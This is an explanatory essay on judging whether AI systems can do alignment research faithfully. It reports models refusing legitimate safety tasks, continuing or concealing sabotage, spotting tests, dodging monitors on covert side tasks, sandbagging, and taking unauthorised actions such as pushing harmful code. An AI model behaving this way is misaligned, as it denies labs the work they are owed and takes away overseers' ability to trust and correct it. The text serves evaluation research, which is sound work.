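A model that refuses alignment work may have ethical objections, sometimes mistaken ones, rather than bad goals. Anthropic investigated why Opus 4.6 refused to build a tool that would disguise test prompts so that a model could not tell it was being tested. Opus 4.6 objected that the tool was deceptive and would undermine safety evaluations. The second objection makes little sense, since the tool was meant to improve those evaluations, and Anthropic wondered whether it was a cover story. Anthropic found that internal patterns associated with harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model was reading the request, and it found no new signs of concealment when the model gave the second objection. It concluded that the model really did see the task as harmful. This evidence is limited because the request itself was about deception, so some of the patterns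 that might have revealed a lie were active anyway.

Anthropic thinks such refusals often happen because a prompt's wording resembles an attempt at misuse, for example when a user justifies a request before anyone has questioned it. Explaining a request may therefore lead to another refusal, although it worked for the AISI researcher with the file of questions and answers. None of Anthropic's own employees had reported refusals that got in the way of their work, apart from occasionally having to reword a prompt.

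Anthropic designed another test to distinguish refusal from sabotage. The company asked models to write a classifier, a program that flags certain inputs, for a use it expected them to dislike. A model could write it properly, openly decline, or write one that only appeared to work. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 never sabotaged the classifier, but Opus 4.1 did 0.8% of the time. In AISI's simulation, Opus 4.1 had refused much less often than Sonnet 4.5 or the Opus 4.5 preview. The tests differ and 0.8% is a small rate, but an evaluator who ranked these three models by refusals alone would have judged Opus 4.1 the most willing to do the research.

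If a model openly declines projects that limit the autonomy of AI systems and accepts all others, a laboratory that relies on it will do less of the research it most needs, even though the model never deceives anyone. The model's reasons for refusing also matter. A model that refuses because it wants people to approve changes to its own training is asking for oversight that developers want to keep, whereas one that refuses in order to defend a model's self-preservation is defending something that alignment research may have to change.

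Training can also reduce refusals without removing the model's objections to the research. Anthropic set out to reduce refusals in Opus 4.6, and on its own set of reasonable safety requests the rate fell from about 60% for the 4.5 models to 14%. AISI found that Opus 4.6 accepted users' explanations more readily, and often completed the technical work while stating its disapproval of the research. Matched tasks would still be needed to check whether it worked as well on research it disapproved of. The target should not be a model that never refuses, because that model would also help with harmful projects.

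### Continuing sabotage that another model began

Kirk, Souly and colleagues, in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tested four later models: Claude Mythos Preview, a preview of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This time the models ran inside Claude Code itself, and each had to do a whole task without human help. According to AISI's accompanying post, the 297 scenarios varied the purpose and method of the research and whether it threatened the tested model's continued operation. None of the models sabotaged any research unprompted. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, though all four sometimes did only part of a task.

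AISI also added a test in which sabotage is already under way. A separate model generates a realistic record of an assistant that has begun to undermine a safety project, including the assistant's reasoning. The evaluators cut the record off and give it to the tested model as the history of its own task. They check whether the model exposes and corrects the problem or actively continues the sabotage. In April, Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and the Opus 4.7 preview in none. These rates count only active continuation, so a model could score 0% and still fail to mention the earlier damage.

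It is unclear how much continuing sabotage reveals about a model's aims, because language models generate text that follows from what came before, and the model may only be keeping up a pattern. The tested models rarely recognised that somebody else had written the earlier steps, so they were probably not continuing just because they had noticed the setup. AISI regards the test as less direct evidence than the unprompted scenarios, and does not know whether models that continue sabotage are also more likely to start it. The result is more directly relevant to laboratories where several models share work. The agents in the weak-to-strong study copied one another's code, for example, so it matters whether a model repairs the damage it inherits.

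Mythos Preview also hid what it was doing more often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Where the record contained reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on, Mythos Preview privately reasoned about sabotage but presented the work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for the other two models. AISI does not know why.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes newer AISI results. By then AISI had new methods for making its simulations realistic and had repeated the tests on the released versions of the older models.

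| Model | Continued sabotage, April 2026 | Continued sabotage, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | – |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 1.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% (preview) | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | – | 0.8% |
| Mythos 5 | – | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | – | 0.1% (2 of 1,482) |

Anthropic judges Opus 5 and Mythos 5 to be about equally capable at AI research and development, but Mythos 5 continued sabotage about a hundred times as often as Opus 5. At least in this test, two models with similar research ability can have very different propensities, as expected under the same-skills view.

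The table also shows how much a rate depends on the test. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 7% to 1.7%, while Opus 4.7's rose from 0% to 0.8%. An evaluator can compare models tested in the same round, but under a fixed standard such as "below 5%", Mythos Preview would have failed in April and passed in July.

A model can also partly refuse a task, which a count of complete refusals would miss. Opus 5 never fully refused a safety research task, but it partly refused in 11.1% of cases. The other models in the July round partly refused in 7.2% (Mythos 5) to 18.1% (Opus 4.7) of cases.

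### Recognising the test

A model that recognises a test could behave well only because it is being tested. AISI checks for this partly by searching transcripts for remarks that the situation might be a test. In the simulation by Souly and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks in 26.5% of cases without a separate reasoning step and 36.3% with one. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively. GPT-5 made none, but the researchers could not see its private reasoning. Such remarks do not necessarily affect a model's behaviour, and the models often went on to work as if the situation were real.

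The evaluators also show a model two transcripts, one from the simulation and one from AISI's everyday use of Claude Code, and ask which is the test. When the simulation used ordinary tasks, the best model in the study by Souly and colleagues, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team had imitated the working environment well. When the simulation used the sabotage scenarios, every model given this comparison could tell the difference, often because the situations were more sensitive and the stakes higher.

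Souly and colleagues suggest that this may matter less than it seems. If a company really did ask a model to reduce another model's self-preservation, the request would look just as suspicious as the test, and the model would presumably behave the same way. That is plausible for a model that is unsure in both situations, but it does not help with a model that waits for the occasional task it is certain is real. Such a model doesn't have to recognise every test, because it can behave well whenever it is in doubt.

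What models say about tests is also a poor guide to what they notice. Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2.3% of AISI's interactions, but picked out the test 80% of the time when asked to choose between two conversations. Anthropic found that this model often registered internally that it was in a test without saying so. By July, Opus 5 could tell real transcripts from simulated versions of the same tasks with 95% accuracy, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7, while it mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of the unprompted scenarios. (AISI had found better ways of asking by then, so the 95% is not directly comparable with the earlier 62%.)

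Evaluators disagree about what to do with such results. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found no serious misalignment in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, but the models talked about tests so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. AISI reported its findings on the same model with warnings. Transformer, a publication about AI, describes a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it says is so aware of evaluations that it may be pretending to behave well to pass them.

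An evaluator could avoid simulations by using real work. Anthropic reran 9,000 requests that its staff had made to Claude Code, this time with Opus 4.6, and flagged no sabotage. Real requests are harder to recognise as a test, but few of them give a model any reason to misbehave. Nobody has yet found a good way to give a model such a reason in a scenario that doesn't look like a test.

### A few hundred scenarios and millions of tasks

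AISI's scenarios cover one kind of misconduct in one kind of job, and a model can behave differently elsewhere. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs in separate tests, and that 17 of the 19 involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cybersecurity safeguards, so the result does not describe ordinary use, but a simulated research job would not have revealed this behaviour. Independent tests also require the developer's cooperation, and eWeek reports that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK before release.

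Even a model that never recognises a test can sabotage research too rarely for a few hundred scenarios to reveal it. Take a model that sabotages one safety task in 10,000, at random. If evaluators run each of the 297 scenarios once, the chance that they see any sabotage is

1 − 0.9999^297 ≈ 0.03

They will therefore see a perfect record 97% of the time. If a company then gives the model a million safety tasks, it should expect the model to sabotage about 100 of them.

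If n independent runs contain no sabotage, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of sabotage is below about 3/n. For 297 runs the limit is 1%, and for Anthropic's 9,000 real requests it is about one in 3,000. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Evaluators could get there by running the 297 scenarios a hundred times each, but they would learn less than from 30,000 different situations, because a model that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again.

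Monitoring of real use covers far more cases. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of Opus 5 caught unwanted acts, such as attempts to get around network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the same upper limit. In both cases the company concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue an aim of its own, so these acts are closer to the automated researchers' cheating than to sabotage. Even at 0.01%, ten million completions would contain 1,000 such acts, and if a long research task took 200 completions, about 2% of tasks would contain at least one.

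The harm from 100 sabotaged tasks in a million depends on which tasks they are. Sabotage scattered at random would resemble the bugs that every laboratory already has to find, but a model that chose its targets could sabotage every test that decides whether its successor is safe. An evaluator who knows only the rate cannot distinguish these cases, and AISI warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when it is confident of success.

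Frequent sabotage also gives people more chances to notice. If a monitor catches each attempt independently with a 50% chance, the chance that it misses all of them is about 3% for five attempts and practically zero for 100. One confirmed case might be enough to withdraw the model. To test how well models evade such a monitor, Anthropic has instructed them to complete a harmful side task alongside their normal work. Opus 4.6 succeeded without arousing suspicion in 18% of attempts, or 46% when it could plan where the monitor could not see. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at such covert tasks, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

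The most dangerous model would therefore misbehave very rarely, or only in ways that the monitor cannot detect. Anthropic tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could commit harmful acts rarely enough to pass testing and still carry them out later. The company concluded that it had not brought out the model's full ability, which made it less confident in the result.

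## Telling inability from unwillingness

Careful sabotage is hard to detect because the work looks good. Weak work is easier to detect, at least on problems people can grade, but its cause is hard to identify. If a model did its best and produced a poor experiment, the developer needs a more capable model. If it held back, the developer has reason to distrust its good work too. If it lacked a tool, an engineer may be able to add it within a week.

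### Why an able model may not deliver

Carlsmith sorts the ways in which automated alignment research could fail. Developers might get an alignment MVP and then give it too little time or computing power, but most of the taxonomy is about why they might never get one. Their models may simply lack the ability to match top human experts. If the models have the ability, developers may still fail to get the work out of them safely, for any of these reasons:

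- the model is scheming
- people can't evaluate the research well enough, so the model learns to flatter their biases or to cheat, or they don't know what to think of its output at all
- there is too little data to train on
- nobody has done the tedious work that the particular task needs, such as building tools and getting a training method to run properly

Several of these can happen together. A laboratory whose model writes vague research proposals may have few good proposals to train it on, reviewers who disagree about which ones are good, and an interface that shows the model only half of the earlier results. None of that involves reluctance on the model's part, but from outside the model could seem to be holding back.

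Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the line between lacking an ability and failing to show it isn't sharp. His working rule is that a model has the ability if it would do the task well with a different input or prompt, and usually also if it needs only a small amount of training. By this rule, a model that designs a good experiment after seeing two examples already had the ability, but one that needs months of training did not. The line is clearest for a schemer, which knows it could do the task and chooses not to.

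Carlsmith expects models to be able to do alignment research before any of them can take control from humans, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to align its own successors. But an AI might take control mainly by hacking and persuasion and leave alignment research for later. Leike told Filan that it is really difficult to know in which order skills appear as models grow. He proposed measuring the dangerous skills, such as telling coherent lies or copying the model's own weights out of the company, and comparing them with how much the model helps with alignment research. Those measurements would show whether a particular model fits Carlsmith's expectation.

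If the expectation is right, there will be a period in which a capable model's poor alignment research is mostly a failure to elicit its abilities. The length of that period matters because a laboratory with two years can collect data and build tools, while one with two months may still be arguing about whether the model can do the research when a more dangerous model replaces it.

### Whether good research needs a mind with strong goals

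Separating ability from willingness would be much less useful if a model could not have the ability without strong aims of its own. In *Why I’m optimistic about OpenAI’s alignment approach* (December 2022), Leike answered an objection of this kind, that any AI that can do alignment research is too dangerous to run.

Consequentialist reasoning means choosing actions by working out what they will lead to. Researchers do this when they look for an indirect route to a result. An AI that does it well enough to work out how to align a much smarter system might also be good at getting around obstacles to its aims, including its overseers. One participant in the discussion attributes the first part of this argument, that an AI able to produce a good alignment plan must be good at consequentialist reasoning, to Yudkowsky.

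Another commenter, replying to Leike, agreed that doing good alignment research takes strong consequentialist reasoning but thought that assisting it does not, since even Google Docs assists it. The commenter was happy to see tools that make researchers 20% more productive but would not call them a plan for solving alignment. In the commenter's view, an AI counts as doing the research only if doubling its GPUs nearly doubles its rate of progress. The commenter also thought that an AI capable of strong consequentialist reasoning has motives. If those motives are bad, the AI may choose its outputs to manipulate its evaluators, which makes evaluation much harder.

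If the commenter is right, an evaluator can't establish a model's ability first and examine its aims later, because the two develop together. A developer who tried to make a model safe by weakening its aims would also make it a worse researcher.

Leike replied that the question could be how much consequentialist reasoning it takes to do 95% or 99% of the work. His example was an AI trained to prove theorems, which plans its way through a proof but has no goals beyond the current theorem. He therefore thought a lot would depend on how long a stretch of work is rewarded as one unit in training.

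Leike went further when he talked to Filan the next year, saying that long-run goals were "not needed at all". A developer can give the AI small, well-defined tasks, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiments, and then combine the results. In each task, the model has to do well over the next few thousand tokens, or pieces of text. People would judge each step as it comes, so training would not have to wait for a research project to finish. Leike accepted that a model trained this way might be less capable than one trained on final results. That would matter for a commercial chatbot, which has competitors, but an automated alignment researcher only has to be useful to its owner.

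Filan objected that this is hard to reconcile with the aim of automating 99.9% of alignment research, because much of the difficulty is working out what an aligned AI needs. He said that even the small task of deciding what to do next requires understanding the big picture. Leike answered that a developer can put the broader goals in the prompt without training the model to pursue them for four years.

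Later experience partly supports Leike. *Alignment is not solved* reports that by the end of 2025 Claude wrote almost all of the research code at Anthropic, ran standard experiments mostly by itself and did most of the transcript reading. People could request each of these tasks separately. In an informal poll at Anthropic, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If the smaller team with tools does at least as much as the full team without them, the tools raise each person's output by at least 11% for a 10% cut and 33% for a 25% cut. That is close to the commenter's 20%, so the poll is good evidence that AI assists researchers, but no evidence that it could do the research itself.

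The 2026 experiments ran well beyond a few thousand tokens. The agents working on weak-to-strong supervision chose their own experiments for five days, and they did worse when the researchers made them follow a fixed sequence of steps. This is evidence against the idea that developers can split research into small pieces with little loss. But the agents were trying to raise a score, and nothing suggests they had aims beyond the experiment. They resembled Leike's theorem prover more than the commenter's dangerous planner, although their cheating shows that even a short-lived goal can lead a model to work around its overseers.

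Neither experiment doubled the number of agents and measured the progress, which was the commenter's standard. Both also had a score to guide the agents, and Leike's small tasks need one or something like it. When the task is to suggest the next experiment, a person has to judge whether the suggestion is good. Dividing research into small tasks therefore makes long-term aims less necessary but leaves people with many small judgements, some of them about fuzzy tasks.

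A model can have strong aims without having bad ones. Carlsmith notes that a field can have a long-term goal without every AI that contributes to it sharing that goal. He has heard the view that any AI doing serious science at the level of top humans would be a schemer by default, and notes that this view implies strong predictions about how much science non-scheming AIs can do. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely, an approach that tolerates more errors than building an AI whose long-term aims people would be happy to see it pursue to the limit.

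So the objection may hold for the hardest part of the work, but it does not rule out telling ability from willingness in the models people can test now. AISI also found that two models of similar research ability continued sabotage at very different rates, which suggests that ability and willingness can vary separately.

### A test with matched tasks

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model holds back on alignment research by giving it 100 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair need the same kind of work, such as cleaning a dataset and training a small model on it, but one serves capabilities research and the other serves alignment research. In this invented example, the model succeeds on 80 of the capabilities tasks and 60 of the alignment tasks.

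The gap is 20 percentage points, and the evaluator first has to check whether chance could explain it. If we treat the two sets of tasks as independent samples, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by luck, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.063

The gap of 0.20 is about 3.2 times its standard error of 0.063. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about once in 600 tries.

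The evaluator reads the 40 failed alignment tasks and finds that the model refused 15 of them. It succeeded on 60 of the 85 tasks it attempted, or 71%. The gap between 80% and 71% is about 1.5 standard errors, and luck alone would produce a gap that large about 14% of the time. On this reading, most of the evidence for a difference came from refusals, which the evaluator can see, and the remaining gap may be luck.

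The 60% is the share of assigned alignment tasks on which a laboratory gets good results, whatever the reason for the rest. The 71% is the model's success rate on the tasks it attempts, which is closer to a measure of ability.

But the model chose which tasks to refuse, so the remaining 85 may not be a fair sample. Leaving out the refused tasks overstates the model's ability if it would have failed them, and understates it if it could easily have done them. If it had attempted all 15, it might have succeeded on none or all of them, so its score on the full set would have been between 60% and 75%.

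The pairs help here, because the evaluator can look at how the model did on the capabilities versions of the 15 refused tasks and then drop both halves of each pair. The result depends on how hard those tasks were:

| Refused tasks whose capabilities version the model solved | Success on the other 85 capabilities tasks | Success on the 85 attempted alignment tasks | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
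| 15 of 15 | 76% | 71% | 0.9 |
| 12 of 15 | 80% | 71% | 1.4 |
| 6 of 15 | 87% | 71% | 2.7 |

In the bottom row, the refused tasks were unusually hard. On the remaining tasks, the model did well on the capabilities versions and much worse on the alignment versions, so a difference that seemed to vanish with the refusals reappears. An evaluator who reported only the 80% and the 71% would have missed it.

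If a real performance gap remains between the alignment and capabilities tasks, an evaluator can conclude that the model tried less hard on alignment only by assuming that these tasks need the same skills to the same degree. Someone who thinks alignment takes a skill of its own will read the same gap as a sign that the model lacks that skill. A researcher who uses the gap to show that the skills differ has to assume that the model tried equally hard on both. Human experts can check that the two tasks in a pair look alike, but tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model.

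### Changing only the purpose

The evaluator can avoid this assumption by giving the model the same task twice, in separate sessions, and changing only the stated purpose. Improving the critics that find errors in AI-written code would be a suitable task, since a model could do it either to catch sabotage or to make a better commercial product.

If the model does worse when the purpose is alignment, missing skill can't be the reason. The evaluator can also use the data more efficiently by counting only the tasks on which the two versions came out differently. Suppose the model succeeded on 25 tasks only with the product purpose and on 5 tasks only with the alignment purpose. The gap in standard errors is then roughly

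(25 − 5) / √(25 + 5) ≈ 3.7

If the versions' results had differed on 60 tasks, with one version doing better on 40 and the other on 20, the gap would still be 20 points but only about 2.6 standard errors. The more a model's results vary from one attempt to the next, the more tasks the evaluator needs.

A changed sentence can also affect a model for reasons unrelated to its aims. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built models, some of which hid an ability, and another team tried to identify which ones did. The second team used many prompts, including Bible verses, to try to bring out hidden abilities. Unrelated prompts often raised the scores of honest models as much as those of models hiding an ability, and different honest models responded to different prompts.

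The evaluator should include versions of the task with no stated purpose and several versions with irrelevant purposes, such as preparing material for a university course. If scores move by 8 points whenever any sentence changes, an 8-point drop under the alignment purpose is little evidence of unwillingness. Wording the alignment purpose in several ways also helps, because a phrase that resembles a request for misuse can make a model less willing to do the task.

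This test works only for tasks that could serve either alignment or an ordinary product. The question of how an AGI would behave if it had a real opportunity to take over, for example, has no ordinary product version, because it makes sense only as an alignment question. For such tasks, the evaluator has to compare performance on two different problems, and can interpret a gap only by assuming something about the skills each problem requires.

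If a model scores equally well on alignment and capabilities tasks, that is evidence that it doesn't hold back on ordinary alignment tasks whenever it sees the word "alignment", but it doesn't establish that the model's motives are good. With 100 tasks in each of two separate sets and a success rate of about 80% on both, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points either way, so a fairly large gap could go unnoticed. The model could also hold back equally on everything, including capabilities research. Or it could work honestly on these tasks because it suspects a test or because none of them matters to it.

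### Recovering a hidden ability

A more direct way to find out whether a model could do better is to make it do better. Researchers practise this on models they have deliberately trained to underperform. In the standard method, password-locking, they train a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a particular password. Afterwards, they can use the password to check how much ability the model was hiding.

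Taylor and colleagues made five models for the final round of their game. Two of them deliberately underperformed: Cedar imitated a weaker model on many tasks, and Oak held back only on a set of hacking puzzles. The other three were honest, though some had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead an investigator. The investigators had 160 hours of work to read the models' output, try prompts and examine internal activity. They caught one of the two models that held back, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three honest ones.

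One of the accused models, Yew, was small, but the other team had padded it with layers that did nothing so that it appeared much larger. It repeated commands that had already failed. The investigators found this suspicious because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better, but Yew was performing as well as it could. An evaluator with high expectations of a new model could likewise mistake inability for unwillingness in its alignment research.

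The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. For each model and each test, they took one correct solution from a stronger model, repeatedly trained the model being tested on it, and measured how much its score rose. This brought out everything Cedar had hidden, and Cedar even scored higher than it had with the password. The investigators ran out of time before trying the method on Oak's hacking puzzles, but a later check showed that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. They got two of the five models right in this round, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

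The investigators did badly even though the training worked, because it also improved honest models. One honest model gained 10 points on a test of difficult science questions, and the investigators kept suspecting it. In tic-tac-toe, most of the models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win every time by repeating the game it had seen. Some of the models had learned to win from the training, so a small amount of training doesn't always reveal an ability the model already had.

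Taylor and colleagues therefore think it may be easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. A company that only wants the work done can train every model on examples without caring whether the model was holding back or needed help. The difference matters for an automated alignment researcher, because a model that needed one example is likely to be useful on the next problem, while a model that hid its ability until it was trained may still be hiding other things.

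Training a model not to refuse requests was much less useful. Refusals dropped to nearly zero, but scores mostly fell, and the hidden abilities stayed hidden. A company that trains a model not to refuse alignment research can't assume that this also stops the model from doing the research badly on purpose.

Later work has made recovery more reliable on models of this kind. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that works without changing the model's weights. It finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates honest answers from deliberately poor ones, then sets the activity along that direction to the value it has in honest answers. On eleven password-locked models, the method recovered 94–101% of the gap between locked and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. It worked similarly on models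 that had learned to underperform through reinforcement learning.

The same study found that accuracy stayed low as the researchers moved the locked model's activity towards its honest value, and rose only when they got close to it. An evaluator who made a smaller adjustment and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the model was not hiding an ability. Failure to bring out an ability is good evidence of inability only when the method is known to work on models like the one being tested.

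These models are probably easier cases than a scheming model would be. Their makers trained them directly to perform badly, so they didn't have to reason about when to hold back. A real schemer might resist the training, or it might have to plan its underperformance in writing, where a monitor could read the plan. Taylor and colleagues warn that their success with training may not carry over to a schemer.

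### Why recovery needs tasks that people can grade

All of these methods use correct answers. To train a model on a demonstration, somebody must know that the demonstration is good. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls this kind of training the most widely adopted approach and notes that it needs only a few correct examples. The paper's own method instead adjusts selected attention heads, parts of the network that pass information between the words of a text, but it still uses 400 multiple-choice questions for supervision and tuning.

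An open-ended research problem may have no correct example to use. The evaluator could instead use reinforcement learning to reward the model's better attempts, but this works only if people can tell which attempts are better. Even then, a model could defeat the training by never making a good attempt, which is called exploration hacking. This is possible because reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time.

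The remaining option is to train the model on tasks that people can grade and hope that it stops holding back on the others. Cedar held back broadly, and a single science example raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points. Oak held back only on those puzzles. When the investigators trained it on a different test, its score on that test rose by 7 points, but its score on the hacking puzzles did not change.

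Oak more closely resembles the model that should concern an alignment team. A model that withheld only its best alignment research would perform normally on coding and mathematics, and further training on those subjects would leave the withholding in place. It could also perform well on any task whose answers looked easy to check, since training is likely to use such tasks, and hold back only on tasks nobody could check. The matched tasks don't help there either, because the evaluator has to score both versions.

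Evidence from inside the model might help, since it doesn't depend on grading the work. The investigators in the auditing game used deception probes, simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is being honest. The probes correctly flagged Cedar on many tests, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the results. They failed on Oak, and habits such as using double negatives triggered false alarms.

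*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* gives more grounds for hope, because a direction that the researchers found using grade-school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge the model was withholding. An evaluator might therefore find a direction using tasks with known answers and apply it to alignment problems whose answers are unknown. But the direction differed depending on whether the model had learned to underperform through prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. An evaluator facing a real model wouldn't know which of these applied, or whether the model was holding back at all. Even if applying the direction changed the model's alignment research, somebody would still have to judge whether the research had improved.

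## Writing the definition and deciding when it is met

No single test among these can settle whether a model can do alignment research and does it faithfully. A definition of the milestone has to combine several tests and state in advance which results count as failure. Otherwise a company that wants to announce an automated alignment researcher can pick whichever test its model passes.

### What existing definitions check

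| | Which tasks the AI does | How well | Grounds for trust | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 plan: a "roughly human-level" researcher | Unspecified | About as well as a human | None in the phrase itself, though the plan included stress tests | The AI writes excellent code and chooses poor questions |
| Leike, talking to Filan in 2023 | 99–99.9% of what alignment researchers do | Well enough to be very useful | People trust that it is "aligned enough to hand off these tasks to" | The remaining 1% contains the decisions that matter most |
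| Carlsmith's alignment MVP | All the cognitive tasks | At or above the level of top human experts | It works safely, perhaps under supervision | Its owner gives it too little time or computing power |
| First agent in the plan of Bowkis and colleagues | Empirical work, such as running experiments and designing tests | Unspecified | Researchers have confirmed that it is not scheming | It cheats or oversells its results without any hidden plan |
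| Agents in Chen and colleagues | One scored problem at a time | Well enough to raise the score | Monitors check the code and the records | The next problem has no score |

"Roughly human-level" is the vaguest of these standards. Filan pointed out that AI is rarely at exactly human level in anything. For example, GPT-4 knew more facts than any person but did arithmetic worse than a person with pen and paper. Leike replied that what mattered was how risky it would be to let the system take over alignment research, and whether it would lie or try to seize power. So even Leike, who led the project, didn't use "human-level" as a test. Since the first such system only had to help align its successor, the milestone doesn't require an AI that can solve the whole alignment problem.

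Leike's percentages depend on which tasks are counted. Suppose a team writes 20 papers a year and then adds agents that write 1,980 more. AI now writes 99% of the papers, but the humans still do all the work they did before. Something like this could easily happen, because agents try far more ideas than people would. The percentage should therefore be a share of the hours of work the team did before automation, because the hours humans still have to spend limit the team's speed.

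Carlsmith's definition requires the most ability because if the AI matches top experts at everything, people can do at least as well as they would have done alone, and much faster. A weaker AI might speed up research while making some of it worse.

The word "safely" in that definition is harder to apply. Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from "hand-off", the point where humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. An MVP may still depend on human supervision, and in principle so could systems well above human level. Supervision needn't slow the work much, because people could read the results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem. But the same model may be safe with a sandbox, a monitor and human reviewers and unsafe without them, so anyone judging whether a model meets the definition has to specify the safeguards too.

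Bowkis and colleagues require their first agent not to be scheming, but they note that such an agent can still commit isolated misbehaviour such as reward hacking. An agent that tricked a scoring server into revealing the answers could therefore qualify. They also require that, if the next agent will do alignment research too, its assessors estimate whether people will be able to evaluate that research well enough to judge the agent after it. If nobody could assess the research, the programme would halt even if the agent were honest.

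Anthropic's researchers use "automated alignment researcher" as the name of a role, which each agent has from the start of the experiment, whatever it goes on to achieve. A reader who mistakes the name of the role for the milestone could conclude that Anthropic reached it in the spring of 2026. Chen and colleagues see their results as evidence for a division of labour in which humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and humans refine those methods.

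### Six conditions

To avoid these gaps, we could define an automated alignment researcher as a particular version of an AI system, running under stated safeguards, that does nearly all the work of human alignment researchers. It must do this work at least as well as top experts, try as hard on alignment as on other research, report accurately on what it did, and have been given alignment work to do.

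| Condition | Test | Result that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Task coverage | Take a list of what alignment teams did before automation and record which tasks still need a person | Humans still do more than 1% of the hours, or all of one kind of task |
| Skill on scored tasks | Give the system and top experts the same new problems, time and access to scores, then check the results on unseen data | The experts do better, the gain disappears on the unseen data, or it damages another ability |
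| Skill on fuzzy tasks | Plant flaws in research and see who finds them; have the system continue half-finished projects | The system misses more flaws than experts do, or experts prefer the original team's next steps |
| Willingness | Change only the stated purpose of a task; run sabotage scenarios; monitor real use | Work gets worse when the purpose is alignment, or the system sabotages work or exceeds its authority |
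| Honest reporting | Compare the system's account of finished work with the record of what it ran, including on impossible tasks | It claims work it didn't do, or hides something that would change the reader's conclusion |
| Assignment | Measure the share of AI research labour that goes to alignment | The share is lower than alignment's share of human researchers |

The 1% limit on the hours left to humans is a choice based on Leike's lower figure. Another evaluator might accept 5%, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 20. Suppose a team spends 400 hours a week on alignment research, including 20 hours deciding what to investigate. An AI that does everything except the deciding covers 95% of the hours. To reach 99%, it can leave only four hours to humans, so it must also do most of the deciding. But if the team spent only four hours a week on these decisions, the AI could reach 99% without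 making any of them. This could well happen in practice, since Leike's team spends so little time on decisions requiring research taste. An AI that leaves one whole kind of task to humans should therefore fail, even if it covers 99% of the hours.

The list also has to cover more than one team's idea of alignment research. If the evaluator takes it only from a company's empirical teams, it will leave out theory. The list should also include assessing the system's successor, since Leike expects the first automated researchers to spend their time on that.

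### Testing fuzzy skill without an answer key

Leike told Filan that it is hard to have alignment researchers grade fuzzy work because there are few of them, their time is expensive, and they disagree about a lot. He preferred a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The evaluator takes a piece of work, such as the analysis of an experiment, and makes a second version with a subtle flaw. A reviewer sees one of the two, chosen at random, and has to say whether there is a flaw. The original doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the altered version is worse. Human experts, the AI, and experts with the AI's help can all take the test.

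The evaluator can use the same material to check whether a model leaves out flaws it could find. First, the evaluator trains a copy of the model to pick out the flawed version, which shows how much information the model has about the flaws. Then the evaluator asks the ordinary model to write a critique and counts how often it mentions the flaw. Leike calls the difference the discriminator-critique gap.

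Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trained copy picks the flawed version out of a pair 90% of the time. Some of those answers will be lucky guesses. If the copy recognises a share k of the flaws and guesses on the rest, then

0.9 = k + (1 − k) / 2

so k is 0.8. If the ordinary model's critiques mention only 55% of the flaws, it leaves out about a quarter of all the flaws even though the information to find them is somewhere in its network. Leike said that a large gap would be very worrying, because it would mean either that the oversight method misses a lot or that the model isn't trying very hard to help. The test therefore provides evidence about willingness as well as skill.

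Filan objected that the trained copy might only learn to recognise what looks like a flaw to people. Leike answered that an AI could plant the flaws and people could check the reason each one makes the work worse, which is easier than finding it. He accepted that this still isn't really ground truth. Another limit is that evaluators can only plant flaws that a human or AI has thought of, so the test won't include a false assumption that the model and all its evaluators share. A system must do well on planted flaws to meet the condition, but doing well doesn't prove that it can judge research nobody understands.

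The reviewers also need some knowledge of the field. When Leike's team gave an AI assistant to people who couldn't code and asked them to find problems in programs, the people didn't know what questions to ask.

### Keeping the trust tests independent

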